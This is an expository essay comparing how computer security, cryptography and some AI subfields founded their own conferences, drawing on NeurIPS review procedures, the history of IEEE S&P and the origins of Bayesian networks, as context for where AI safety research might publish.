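# Founding a dedicated conference or publishing in the mainstream: security, fairness and AI safety compared

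## What conferences, tracks and workshops do for a research field

Members of a research field need somewhere to meet and judge one another's work. In computer science this is usually a conference, an annual meeting whose organisers select papers by peer review and publish them. When a new field grows out of an older one, its members can found their own conference or journal (a dedicated venue) or keep sending papers to the conferences of the older field (the parent field). Computer security researchers, who protect systems against attackers, have had their own symposium since 1980. Algorithmic fairness researchers, who study how automated decisions treat different groups of people, went from a workshop to a conference, FAccT. AI safety researchers, who work on preventing severe harm from capable AI systems, have published almost entirely at the three big general machine learning conferences,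 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They began to build archival venues, whose papers are the permanent version of record, only in 2025 and 2026.

### Why conferences carry careers

In most sciences, promotion committees look for journal articles, so computer scientists had to ask for an exception. In 1999 the Computing Research Association (CRA), a North American body of university departments and laboratories, approved a memo for such committees, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. It explained why experimental researchers preferred conferences. A conference paper reached print in about seven months, compared with one to two years for a journal article. It got four or five reviews instead of two or three, and the researcher could present it to peers. However, page limits were tight and researchers had little time to polish their papers. Theorists were somewhat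 different because they had long expanded their conference papers into journal articles afterwards.

*Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), which is current CRA guidance, still describes peer-reviewed conferences as the field's primary place of publication, on a par with journals or preferred to them. The same group's longer companion document, *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (2025), warns that a venue's quality is a useful but not definitive sign of a paper's quality, since good venues publish minor papers and minor venues also publish good ones. It also concedes that there are now so many publications that some peers cannot evaluate a candidate's work fully, and that counting papers has increased as a result.

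This matters a lot for a new field. A committee that cannot judge a paper will look at the name of the conference, and it can't learn anything about the paper's quality from the name of a conference founded last year.

### One paper's path to a decision

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook sets out the procedure for authors and reviewers. Authors upload an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, excluding references and appendices. They label it with a type of contribution, such as theory or negative results, and reviewers adjust their expectations to the label. Reviewers then bid by marking the papers they would like to review, and the organisers use the bids to assign papers. Each reviewer scores the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, gives it an overall score from 1 to 6, and states how confident they are.

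An area chair, a researcher responsible for a batch of papers, reads the reviews and writes the authors an initial summary of the objections that will decide whether the paper is accepted. In 2026 the authors had from July 27 to August 3 to respond, according to the NeurIPS newsletter (2026). The reviewers and the area chair then discuss the paper without the authors, and the area chair recommends acceptance or rejection. A senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs, checks that they apply the same standard and discusses the proposed decisions with the programme chairs, who run the process. If the paper is accepted, someone has to travel to the conference to present it.

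The NeurIPS main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 of them (24.52%), according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). The NeurIPS fact sheet (2025) lists 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs, so area chairs had about eleven submissions each on average.

A paper on an unfamiliar subject can go wrong in this process when it is matched with reviewers and when its significance is judged. Amato and colleagues report that conference organisers across computing struggle to find reviewers with the right expertise. A small field has few such reviewers. To earn a clear "accept" at NeurIPS, a paper needs high potential value for at least one sub-area of AI, or moderate to high impact on several. Somebody has to decide whether a new topic is a sub-area of AI at all, and whether value to it is worth a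 place. In the handbook's advice to area chairs, the organisers write, "Unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't." This is their impression and not a measurement, but they have little reason to exaggerate it.

For 2026 the NeurIPS organisers tried a partial remedy. *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) acknowledged that area chairs' judgement largely determines the programme. The organisers planned to give each area chair papers from a single subject area where possible, and to hold forums before the deadline where area chairs could agree on the standards of their own subcommunity. A field with enough area chairs could then gain some of the control that people usually seek by founding a conference.

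### The ladder from social event to journal

A research field can take several steps short of founding a conference. They differ in who controls the reviewing and in who comes across the work without looking for it.

| Option | Who picks the reviewers | Who sets the criteria | Does a paper count for hiring? | Who happens to walk past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social event | Nobody; there are no papers | Nobody | No | Curious attendees of the host conference |
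| Workshop | The workshop's organisers | The workshop's organisers, within the host's rules | Little | Host attendees who stay for the workshop days |
| Track | The host conference | The track's chairs, within the host's process | Yes, as a conference paper | Everyone at the main conference |
| Co-located conference | Its own organisers | Its own organisers | Only if it publishes papers and has a reputation | Host attendees who come early or stay late |
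| Independent conference | Its own programme chairs | Its own programme chairs | Yes, once committees know its name | Mostly people already interested |
| Journal | Its editors | Its editors | Yes | Nobody, unless a conference lends it wall space |

A social event takes little effort to organise, and NeurIPS (2026) lets any registered attendee propose one. FAccT (2026) listed an "AI Safety Social" in Montréal, an informal evening for conference attendees and the city's AI safety community. Such an event brings people from two fields together, which few papers do, but it gives them nothing to list on a CV.

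A new field can first choose its own reviewers at workshops. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026) ask organisers to name a programme committee large enough to give each paper three reviews, and they list forming communities as a purpose of workshops. Organisers can also set unusual review criteria. For example, one of the two tracks in AI for Meta-Science's *Call for Papers* (2026) takes position papers, which reviewers judge mainly on the argument, giving little weight to empirical novelty.

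Relying on workshops has two drawbacks. First, NeurIPS workshop papers are all non-archival, meaning they do not appear in the proceedings, so authors can still publish the work formally elsewhere and usually need to. Second, the host conference decides each year whether to hold the workshop. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, about 22%, a slightly lower rate than for main-track papers the year before. According to Zamzmi and colleagues, a record of past workshops neither helps nor hurts a proposal, so a field that relies on a workshop has to compete for it again each year.

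A track has the opposite strengths. The Evaluations and Datasets track at NeurIPS (2026) has its own reviewing guidelines but shares the main track's timeline and overall process. Its researchers present at the main event, to people who came for other subjects. A track may be all that researchers need if their papers fail the ordinary criteria for a fixable reason, such as presenting a dataset instead of a new algorithm. But they have to persuade the parent conference's organizers to open the track, and the organizers can close it.

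Organizers who co-locate an event with a larger conference try to stay independent while also attracting that conference's attendees. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, has scheduled its "UnConference" in Paris for December 8, 2026, at the start of the NeurIPS satellite event there. Participants supply the sessions, in any format, and can present papers that leading machine learning venues have already accepted, so the meeting does not need to confer prestige. A co-located event's independence can still be limited, as under FAccT's bylaws, which require such events to have the conference's official endorsement.

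The founders of an independent conference control how it runs, but they have to build all of it and tend to borrow existing practices. The organisers of Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN), a conference on computational models of the mind and brain, run their young proceedings track with a reviewing system more common in machine learning, according to CCN's *Senior Area Chair Guidelines*. Owning a conference therefore changes who fills its posts but does not guarantee a different kind of review.

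Journals have no annual deadline, and editors can send a paper back for revision more than once. But journals don't give researchers a place to come across each other's work in person. To make up for this, the organisers of NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 papers from three journals to this December's conference, including 64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Their stated aim was to give the papers more visibility.

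### What to look for in each case

A choice of venue could affect a field in many ways. Four of them leave traces that an outsider can check.

A venue's reviewing standards include what a paper must show to be accepted and whether the reviewers know the subject. The observable sign of these standards is how the venue's written criteria compare with those of its parent conference. The acceptance rate is a poor substitute because it depends as much on who submits as on how strict the reviewers are.

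Insularity is the degree to which a field's members write with, cite and hear only one another. Researchers can measure it in a co-author network as the share of links that join two members of the same group, which network researchers call homophily. They need to compare that share with a baseline, because members of a large group would mostly write with one another even if they chose co-authors at random.

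Recruitment is the arrival of new people in a field, measured by the number of authors each year whose earlier papers were about something else. Students who start out in the field also count as growth, but their numbers are weaker evidence of whether it is attracting researchers from the parent field.

A subfield's influence on its parent field is visible when the parent field changes its requirements for all papers. Reviewers at NeurIPS, for example, can now flag any submission for discrimination and bias, or for safety and security. Such a rule is good evidence that a concern has spread, but weaker evidence of who spread it.

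### Organising a movement and hardening a boundary

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, gave a sociological account of how new research programmes win recognition, and on the whole it favours getting organised. They treated such programmes as a kind of social movement, in which a group pursues an intellectual project together against resistance from colleagues. They argued that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are unhappy with the field's dominant tendencies, and more likely to succeed when it has resources such as jobs, funding and prestige, and when its members have places to stay in contact with possible recruits. Its success also depends, they argued, on whether members can frame their ideas to address the concerns of people already in the field. *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, identifies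 money and opportunities to publish as the two fundamental resources.

This rests on a view of science that many scientists dislike. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel said the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. On his account, an idea needs to be good, but it succeeds only when its supporters build networks and alliances.

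A dedicated conference fits this account well in some respects. It immediately creates opportunities to publish, and it gives students a yearly occasion to meet the people they might work for. It also adds seats on programme committees, and Amato and colleagues note that service on these committees shapes the direction of a discipline. But prestige is also a resource, and the parent field's conferences have most of it, along with the potential recruits. The point about framing arguably favours the mainstream outright, since an author who has to get past machine learning reviewers must explain why a machine learning researcher should care. The theory therefore supports organising much more strongly than it supports leaving the mainstream. Frickel and Gross also meant their propositions as a starting point drawn from the case studies they had, not as established laws.

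The opposing worry is that a field's own institutions can close it off. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that a discipline's boundaries shape what its researchers read, whom they collaborate with, how they evaluate work and which trends they take seriously. Boundaries also affect whom outsiders treat as experts and invite into political discussions. Both effects, they argue, grow stronger as institutions such as journals, conferences, funding bodies and departments make the boundary more solid. They want "AI safety" to cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including research on bias and privacy, and they think a narrower definition leaves useful people out of the discussion.

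The claim about conferences is a premise of their argument, which they support by citing sociologists of academic disciplines rather than by measuring anything. It is plausible, but the same boundary that narrows what researchers read also gets them recognised as experts, and a field might accept some insularity in exchange for that recognition.

Their evidence also suggests that a field's boundaries can become fixed without a conference. They quote a research institute, a discussion website and several researchers who defined AI safety by catastrophic risk, and they trace that definition back to the origin of the phrase. AI safety had no archival conference of its own during this time. Websites, funders and job titles can apparently set boundaries too, and if so, publishing at NeurIPS does not guarantee that a field stays open.

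### Why later success may not be the venue's doing

Fields do not choose their venues at random, so any comparison between them can mislead. If a field doubles in size in the five years after it founds a conference, the conference may have drawn people in, or the field may already have been growing fast and founded a conference because it could at last fill one. Frickel and Gross's propositions imply the same problem, since funding and eminent supporters make it easier to launch a conference but would also help a field to prosper without one.

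The bias can also run the other way. If researchers leave because reviewers in the parent field keep rejecting their work, and the field continues to ignore them afterwards, their departure did not cause the neglect. Failures are also harder to find, because few people remain to write the history of a conference that folded after two years. Frickel and Gross partly address this by drawing on negative cases as well as positive ones. Frickel nonetheless told Muehlhauser that case studies by their nature do not yield general knowledge, and asked for explicitly comparative research.

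NeurIPS turns down hundreds of workshop proposals a year, so a better test would compare how subjects developed after their proposals were narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected. Even that would be imperfect, because the chairs decide by consensus rather than simply adding up scores, which leaves no clean cut-off between the two groups. With only a handful of historical cases, the most useful check is the order of events. If new authors were already arriving in large numbers before the first call for papers, the conference did not start the rise, though it may have kept it going.

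## Computer security: a symposium of its own since 1980

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) has run for 46 years, long enough to check whether the field of computer security grew before or after the symposium began. It is the field's longest-running research meeting, and regulars still call it "Oakland", after the city where it met for its first three decades. Its sponsor is the IEEE Computer Society, a large professional association, so the founders had a venue separate from the operating systems and networking conferences but still inside the profession.

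### Fifty people who wanted company

Stan Ames and George Davida organised the first meeting in April 1980. Neumann, Peisert and Schaefer (2014), two of whom were there, put the attendance at 50 and describe the meeting as closer to an informal workshop than to a modern conference. The organisers started with invited papers and panels, and calls for papers came later. *Reflections on the 30th Anniversary of the IEEE Symposium* (Neumann, Bishop and colleagues, 2010) lists 46 participants by name, including Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who had proposed public-key cryptography in 1976.

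The 1980 symposium probably did publish proceedings, although there were none according to IEEE S&P's *History of the Security and Privacy Symposium*. dblp's *1st S&P 1980*, an entry in a computer science bibliography, lists the titles and page numbers of 19 papers in a published volume. Judging by the titles, seven were about cryptography, and most of the others were about protecting databases and operating systems. Ames, Davida and their fellow organiser Rein Turn wrote or co-wrote four of the 19, which gives an idea of how small the circle was.

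Security researchers had places to publish before 1980. Some of the most influential early work was in reports to sponsors, such as Willis Ware's for the RAND Corporation in 1970 and James Anderson's for the US Air Force in 1972. Other papers appeared in general venues. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published their principles for protecting information in computers in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in 1975. Diffie and Hellman's paper came out in an IEEE journal on information theory, and the RSA cipher in *Communications of the ACM*, a general computing journal, in 1978. These papers became famous, and we can't infer from them how many others reviewers rejected.

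Still, the founders' own accounts contain no complaint about rejection. In 2007 Davida answered emailed questions from Cynthia Irvine, the incoming chair of the IEEE committee that oversees the symposium (Davida and Irvine, 2007, *History*). He recalled that he and Turn had founded the committee, probably in 1979, and had then moved quickly to organise a conference because one was needed. Approval and funding did not take long because the society was "eager to delve into the area". Davida warned that his memory was getting hazy, but his dates fit the symposium's start in 1980.

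So the founders mostly wanted to meet other people working on security. Sociologists such as Frickel and Gross expect a new movement to meet resistance from colleagues, but here a large professional body was willing to pay for the first meeting. Security is therefore a poor test of whether a new conference can save a field that has been excluded from its parent discipline.

### What a small, sponsored field chose to study

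The founders' circle also had funding. In their 2010 retrospective, Neumann and colleagues write that security research before 1980 had almost no relevant funders other than a handful of US government bodies, including the Air Force, the Navy, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Bureau of Standards. Several people who attended the symposium later ran research programmes at such agencies.

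In the 1980s, the symposium's programme reflected these sponsors' problems. Many papers dealt with multilevel security, which means keeping secret and less secret data apart on one computer, and with mathematical proofs that a system does so. The sponsors also affected what could be published. Clark Weissman's paper on Blacker, a military encryption system, was acclaimed when he presented it in 1988 but was not cleared for publication until 1992.

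The retrospective suggests that the dominance of "Formal Methodism" began to end in 1989. In November 1988 a self-spreading program, the Internet Worm, had disabled a sizeable part of the early internet. The 1989 symposium had four papers and a panel on intrusion detection and virus-related flaws, including a close analysis of the worm. The balance of the programme seems to have changed only because of this outside event.

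The symposium accepted papers from critics all along, despite its apparent insularity. In 1982 Steve Lipner presented one on how multilevel security might work in commercial applications. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses, unlike the military, mainly need protection against improper changes to data, and their paper became one of the most cited of the period. Funding probably did more than having a separate conference to concentrate attention on military problems, since the same agencies were already paying for the research before 1980.

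Attendance grew quickly at first and then stopped growing. By IEEE S&P's estimates, 100 people attended in 1982, 300 in 1987 and 345 in 1988. The available estimates for 1989 to 2011 are all between 200 and 350, with a low of about 200 in the mid-1990s. By the end of this period the hotel was limiting numbers, and the organisers moved the symposium to San Francisco in 2012 because it had outgrown the number of people the hotel's fire regulations allowed. But the hotel's capacity doesn't explain why only 200 people came in 1994, since it had held 345 in 1988. Two rival conferences, CCS and NDSS, started in the early 1990s and may have drawn some people away.

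### From open discussion to one paper in eight

As the symposium grew, authors and committee members complained that places were limited and that reviewing was sometimes biased. In response, the organisers introduced blind reviewing, which hides the authors' names. Neumann and colleagues recall in their 2014 article that acceptance decisions grew harder and standards gradually became much more rigorous, although the organisers still liked controversial papers.

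The organisers also kept to a single track, with every talk in the same room. This let cryptographers, system builders and everyone else hear the same talks, but it fixed the number of papers the symposium could accept while submissions kept rising. By 2014 its acceptance rate had been well below 15 percent for many years, sometimes in the high single digits, while the other large security conferences had let theirs rise to between 15 and 20 percent.

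To cope with the load, the programme committee replaced its single round of reviews with three. It rejected some papers after each round so that the remaining ones got more attention, and the members met in person to choose the programme only after the last round. This saved work on weak papers but helped strong ones less, since they still had to compete for the same few places.

Neumann and colleagues wondered whether, at acceptance rates of 10 to 15 percent, a top-quality paper's chances came down to "a crap shoot". They concluded that acceptance was a sign of quality but that rejection did not mean a paper was bad. They had no measurements to support this, and all three had long been close to the symposium, so it is an insiders' worry rather than a finding. It is plausible, though, because when there is room for only one paper in eight, many papers near the cut-off will be about equally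 good, and a small disagreement between reviewers can decide which get in.

Having four large conferences softens this problem. If, for illustration, a good paper had a one in three chance at each conference and the decisions were independent, the chance that at least one of the four would accept it would be 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80 percent. A field with only one conference of its own would not have this protection. But several committees end up reviewing the same paper, which adds to the load that made them so selective.

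### What security reviewers ask for

IEEE S&P now has two submission deadlines a year, according to its latest call for papers, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*. For the first deadline, reviewers rejected the weakest papers after about six weeks. The remaining authors could exchange anonymous messages with their reviewers for up to eleven days, and received a decision about three months after submitting. Authors must wait a year from the original submission before resubmitting a rejected paper to S&P.

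The committee also publishes a short statement with each accepted paper, explaining why it accepted the paper and listing any remaining concerns. Authors can reply in print, or fix a problem and have a committee member remove the concern. Readers can therefore see some of the standard that reviewers applied, which they can't learn from an acceptance rate.

Some of the criteria are specific to security. Theorists must argue convincingly that their results matter in practice. The organisers expect researchers who find a flaw in a real system to tell the vendor, normally before they submit and at the latest by the time they answer the reviews. They also invite "systematization of knowledge" papers, which don't need new results and are judged on how well they organise existing work. A general conference could adopt these rules but would have less reason to.

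mohannadcse, in *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, gives a committee member's view of how reviewers apply the criteria. He reviewed 20 papers, of which the committee accepted two. Many of the others had uncovered real and previously unknown vulnerabilities, but most of them lacked a clear research question or a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they know and what they can do. The committee did accept one paper with thin scientific framing because the vulnerabilities in it were so serious. Twenty papers are a small sample, but they suggest that specialist reviewers were not simply being generous to their own subject. They had developed a particular idea of what separates a research paper from a bug report.

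### The Linux kernel paper and ethics review

Specialist reviewing failed badly in one well-documented case. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota studied whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software through small patches that appear to fix something. They tested this by sending patches to the volunteers and engineers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without telling them it was an experiment.

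IEEE S&P (2021) later published the programme committee's account. Four reviewers read the paper, and their scores put it in the top 5 percent of submissions. One of them briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, and nobody followed it up. The committee met online because of the pandemic, and it did not discuss the paper because all four reviewers were in favour.

After the authors posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020, people outside the committee objected. Linderud, Torres-Arias and colleagues, who were security engineers and academics, wrote to the committee's chairs asking them to reconsider. The chairs asked the authors to consult their university's ethics board, which decided that the study was not human-subjects research, and the committee kept the paper. The committee later said it had been a mistake to ask the authors to do this, because researchers should get such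 a decision before they run an experiment.

In April 2021 an unrelated project by the same group brought the paper back to public attention, and this time the whole committee investigated. It found that the ethics board had received too little detail, and that the researchers could have answered their question with much less risk by simulating an open-source project. Kernel developers had accepted none of the three buggy patches, for reasons not necessarily related to the bugs, and the committee concluded that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper before the committee could vote, writing that they should have worked with the kernel community and obtained consent.

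The case is stronger evidence against relying on high scores than it is of insularity, because four favourable experts had missed both an ethical problem and a weakness in the central evidence. Security researchers are used to attacking things, and the people who complained were outside the committee, but many of these critics were also security specialists, and a face-to-face meeting might have caught the problem.

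For 2022 the organisers planned a standing ethics committee that could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit, and checkboxes for authors and reviewers to flag concerns. They took the idea from machine learning and named as a model a similar process that ICLR had recently introduced. By 2026 the arrangement had changed slightly. The ethics committee consists of programme committee members and can recommend rejection to the chairs, and every author has to include a section on ethics. NDSS now has an ethics review board, and USENIX (2024), the association behind the USENIX Security Symposium, introduced new ethics guidelines for its 2025 meeting.

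### More papers than a meeting can hold

Submissions to S&P have grown more than sixfold since 2013. The figures below for years up to 2024 come from an unofficial table in zhangzhangup's *Computer-Security-Conference-Acceptance-Rate*, the 2026 figures come from mohannadcse, and the attendance figures come from IEEE S&P.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
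| 2013 | 315 | 38 | 12.1% | 476 |
| 2016 | 413 | 55 | 13.3% | 578 |
| 2019 | 679 | 84 | 12.4% | 739 |
| 2022 | 1,012 | 147 | 14.5% | 796, partly online |
| 2024 | 1,449 | 258 | 17.8% | 746 |
| 2026 | 1,995 | 253 | 12.7% | No figure yet |

The acceptance rate rose above 15 percent in 2023 and 2024 but was back near its old level by 2026, because submissions kept growing while the number of accepted papers did not. Attendance has changed little since 2019, apart from the online meetings during the pandemic, and it fell to 669 in 2025. The number of attendees per accepted paper fell from about twelve in 2013 to fewer than three in 2024.

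The symposium's purpose has changed. Its founders wanted to meet other people working on security, and for decades everyone could listen to every talk. In 2026 each paper got a talk of roughly five to seven minutes followed by a poster, which the organisers attributed to venue limits and costs. Many authors probably now value having a paper accepted more than presenting it.

The three other large security conferences are under similar pressure:

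- **USENIX Security** received 83 submissions in 2001 and 1,316 in 2021, when reviewers accepted 246 of them (18.7%), according to *Conference Information*, a page on a conference-tracking site. Most authors at the 2026 meeting were due to get three minutes to speak. USENIX reserved twelve-minute talks for papers that won awards and for others that the chairs selected at random.
- **CCS**, the Conference on Computer and Communications Security, belongs to the ACM, the other large computing association. It held its 32nd edition in Taipei in October 2025, as dblp's *32nd CCS 2025* records.
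- **NDSS**, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, received 1,311 valid submissions for 2025, almost twice as many as the year before, and accepted 211 (16.1%), according to Okhravi and Pöpper (2025), in *NDSS'25 Statistics*. For 2026, reviewers considered 1,481 papers and accepted 265 (17.9%), according to the Internet Society's *Proceedings of the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium* (2026). The organisers let authors publish without presenting, and only about 200 of the papers got a talk.

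S&P and NDSS each limit an author to six submissions per cycle, and USENIX allows seven. The 167 members of NDSS's programme committee wrote 3,629 reviews for the 2025 meeting, or about 22 each, and NDSS expanded the committee to 274 the following year. Running their own conferences has not spared security researchers the overload that NeurIPS faces, but it lets them decide how to deal with it.

Much of the new work is about AI. At NDSS in 2025, machine learning security was the largest topic among both accepted and rejected papers. USENIX (2025) now warns authors that USENIX Security is "a systems security venue" and that AI papers must matter to the wider systems security community. Security has thus become the parent field of a newer specialty, which has had its own conference, on secure and trustworthy machine learning, since 2023.

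### The cryptographers found their own association

At the first symposium, cryptographers and people who built secure systems shared a programme but did not always attend the same sessions. According to the 2010 retrospective by Neumann and colleagues, the cryptographers left during a systems session to talk privately at two meetings, the first in 1980. The 2014 article by Neumann and colleagues says that in 1981 the members of a cryptography panel walked out and missed the next panel, on operating systems and formal methods. The two accounts are compatible if 1981 was the second occasion.

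The systems people and the cryptographers had little to say to each other. Some of the systems people talked about which properties of a program are impossible to decide, while some of the cryptographers presented highly theoretical proofs. Partly in response, the 1982 organisers put operating systems, cryptography and formal methods on a single panel. By then cryptographers also had their own meeting, Crypto, first held in Santa Barbara in 1981.

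Cryptographers founded their association at Crypto '82, the second Crypto conference. Its organiser, David Chaum, proposed an international body in his opening remarks, and the attendees nominated a planning committee of seven. The historian David Kahn, a committee member, reported in the journal *Cryptologia* in January 1983 (reprinted in *Accounts of IACR Formation*) that people saw a need for coordination after so many conferences in a short time. The new International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) would coordinate the dates, places and programmes of meetings, run some of them, and publish a bulletin. It was already helping to sponsor a European conference in March 1983.

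Like the founders of S&P, the association's founders did not claim that anyone was rejecting their papers. They already had more meetings than they could keep track of, so the association organised an existing community. Academic theorists were not the only people behind it, since four of the seven planners worked for companies and one for a US national laboratory.

The cryptographers, however, faced opposition from the US government. In 1978 it put a secrecy order on an encryption device for which Davida had sought a patent, which barred him from discussing it. The government withdrew the order after protests. Davida told Irvine that the NSA had moved against him and one other person, and that the dispute led the American Council on Education to set up a committee on public cryptography. The committee recommended that researchers voluntarily let the agency see their papers before publication.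 Davida cast the only vote against this, and by his account the scheme failed.

This gave cryptographers a good reason to want meetings that no government agency controlled. It also put them in a different position from the systems researchers, who had few sources of money besides the NSA. Marvin Schaefer and Robert Morris, both chief scientists at the agency's computer security centre, were regulars at S&P. But the 1983 accounts give coordination as the reason for founding the association and do not mention the NSA. The conflict may have strengthened the founders' resolve, but there isn't enough evidence to call it the cause.

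### Did cryptography become insular?

The best-known criticism of the field's culture came from an insider, the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway. In his 2015 essay *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, he argued that cryptography is political because it determines who can do what with information. Edward Snowden had revealed the scale of government surveillance two years earlier, and Rogaway thought the field had failed by doing so little to prevent it. He wanted cryptographers to pay attention to the social consequences of their work as well as to puzzles and mathematics.

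One of Rogaway's examples is Chaum's 1981 method for sending email without revealing who was writing to whom. Chaum founded the cryptographers' association, but if Rogaway is right, the research on anonymous communication that grew from this idea, one of his most important, took place mostly outside the main cryptography conferences. People at those conferences built on a more mathematical tradition of defining and proving security.

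The criticism is mainly about which problems cryptographers choose, and having a separate association is only one possible explanation for those choices. Cryptographers have close ties to theoretical computer science and could have acquired the same preferences there. Their funders and employers also had little interest in work that would hinder surveillance. To blame the venue, one would have to show that cryptographers who stayed at S&P chose different problems from those who left.

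Defenders of theory can point out that it often becomes useful much later. For example, theorists worked for decades on proofs that let a computer check a calculation without redoing it. In 2013 *Pinocchio*, a paper that made such checks nearly practical, won the best paper award at S&P. NDSS 2026 included work on the same kind of proof and on computing with encrypted data. These examples are evidence against the charge that theory is useless, but not against Rogaway's complaint about whom cryptographers were choosing to help.

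Cryptography and S&P were never completely separate. An earlier retrospective by Neumann and colleagues lists S&P papers on cryptographic protocols throughout the 1990s, although they wrote in 2014 that cryptography had recently returned to the symposium through its applications. Stephen Kent, one of the seven planners of the IACR, chaired S&P in 1997. The 2025 symposium took place "in cooperation with" the IACR, according to IEEE S&P's *46th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*. Researchers had arrived at a rough division in which the deepest theory went to Crypto and applied work could go to either conference.

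Real World Crypto, an annual meeting that began in the early 2010s, before Rogaway's essay, was an attempt to narrow the remaining gap. It brings researchers together with engineers who use cryptography in products and internet standards. It consists of talks and publishes no proceedings, so an engineer can describe a deployed system without writing a research paper, and a researcher can speak there and still publish elsewhere. The IACR now runs it alongside its traditional conferences. The meeting is a simple remedy for theorists' isolation from practitioners, but it is less suited to Rogaway's problem, because many of the practitioners work for the companies and institutions whose priorities he wanted his colleagues to question.

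### Tenure, newcomers and the older fields

The symposium eventually earned a reputation that helps people get jobs. Neumann and colleagues write that S&P has unusually high influence with tenure committees, comparable to top systems conferences such as SOSP, the ACM's symposium on operating systems. They suggest several reasons, including its breadth, its age, its link to a professional society and the willingness of leading researchers to volunteer. They had a stake in the matter, since one of them, Peisert, was about to become the symposium's general chair. But their account is consistent with the large number of researchers who submit papers despite a one in eight chance of acceptance. It also describes the symposium after 34 years, so it offers little reassurance to a student deciding whether to publish at a new conference.

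There is less evidence that S&P drew researchers into security from other fields. Some people did bring ideas from elsewhere. In 1994, for example, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues used a method modelled on how immune systems recognise foreign cells to detect unauthorised changes in a computer. Later programmes included papers on voting machines, medical implants and the re-identification of people in supposedly anonymous data. But established security researchers can also take up new topics, so the range of topics is better evidence of the symposium's openness than of recruitment.

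The timing does not suggest that the founding itself brought people in for long. Attendance was almost the same in 2011 (350) as in 1988 (345), and the big rise in submissions came later. Submissions to USENIX Security also rose, from 204 in 2011 to 1,316 in 2021, roughly the same period in which S&P's rose sharply. The cause was probably something outside the individual conferences, such as the spread of computers into phones, cars and payments, and the growing damage from attacks. By then, S&P could offer the new arrivals an established place to publish.

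Security researchers also kept their links to the older fields. Roger Needham, known for his work on operating systems, and Vern Paxson, known for measuring internet traffic, both chaired the S&P programme committee. Operating systems conferences also went on accepting security work. Researchers presented HiStar, a system that controls where sensitive data can flow, at OSDI in 2006. At SOSP in 2009, the developers of seL4 presented a machine-checked proof that an operating system kernel meets its specification. Researchers at S&P had pursued a similar goal in the early 1980s.

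Some of the work also reached ordinary computers. In 2026 NDSS gave an award for lasting influence to Stephen Smalley and Robert Craig for their 2013 paper on mandatory access control for Android, a way of enforcing limits that individual apps cannot override. Google built this kind of control into Android. But the 2010 retrospective ends with a complaint that people frequently ignore the lessons of security research in practice, citing the continuing spread of malware.

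These examples show that a separate conference did not cut security off from operating systems research, but not how much the conference changed that research, since people who build operating systems had their own reasons to worry about attacks. A yearly count of security papers at SOSP, starting before 1980, would be a better measure of that change, especially alongside a count of how often those papers cited work from S&P.

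## Probabilistic reasoning and deep learning: two AI subfields that founded conferences

Unlike the founders of computer security's symposium, two groups of AI researchers complained about rejection and went on to found their own meetings. In 1985, researchers who wanted AI programs to reason with probabilities started a workshop called Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). In 2013, researchers in deep learning, which trains networks of many layers of simple units on large amounts of data, held the first International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Both groups began as minorities and saw their ideas become standard. Their success does not show that a neglected group should leave, mainly because in both cases the methods began to work at about the time the group left.

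### Why AI researchers distrusted probability

In the early 1980s, expert systems reasoned with if-then rules, and many expressed uncertainty with improvised scores called certainty factors. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, later told *Communications of the ACM* that rule-based systems were brittle. In *Fond Memories From an Old Student*, Pearl's first graduate student, Purcell, recalls that people dismissed actual probabilities because they presumed a program would need exponentially many of them.

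If a program deals with n yes-or-no facts, those facts have 2ⁿ possible combinations. The probabilities of all the combinations add up to 1, so a complete table takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. For 30 symptoms and diseases, that is over a billion numbers, which no doctor could supply.

Pearl's answer was to draw a graph showing which facts directly influence which others. Researchers now call this a Bayesian network. Suppose that a burglar (B) or an earthquake (E) can set off a home alarm (A), and that an earthquake can also lead to a radio report (R). If nothing else connects these four facts, then

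P(B, E, A, R) = P(B) × P(E) × P(A | B, E) × P(R | E)

where P(R | E) means the probability of a report given whether there was an earthquake. The right-hand side takes 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 8 numbers, while the full table takes 15. The saving grows quickly with size. If each of 30 facts depends directly on at most three others, 240 numbers are enough.

A network also lets a program reason both from causes to effects and from effects to causes. A ringing alarm makes a burglary more likely, but a radio report of an earthquake then makes the burglary less likely again, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Pearl thought the leading methods of the 1970s could not combine the two directions properly, according to Nilsson in *Questions and Answers*.

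### How closed were the main conferences?

Participants agree that the mood in AI was hostile to probabilistic reasoning. Horvitz (2012), in *Reflections about Judea Pearl and his Contributions*, remembers learning as a new graduate student that most AI researchers treated uncertainty as a nuisance and probability as a "foreign antigen". Parsons (1994), in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, reports that the founders of UAI felt they were not getting a fair hearing. Parsons attended the conference as a non-probabilist, so he had little reason to exaggerate the probabilists' grievances.

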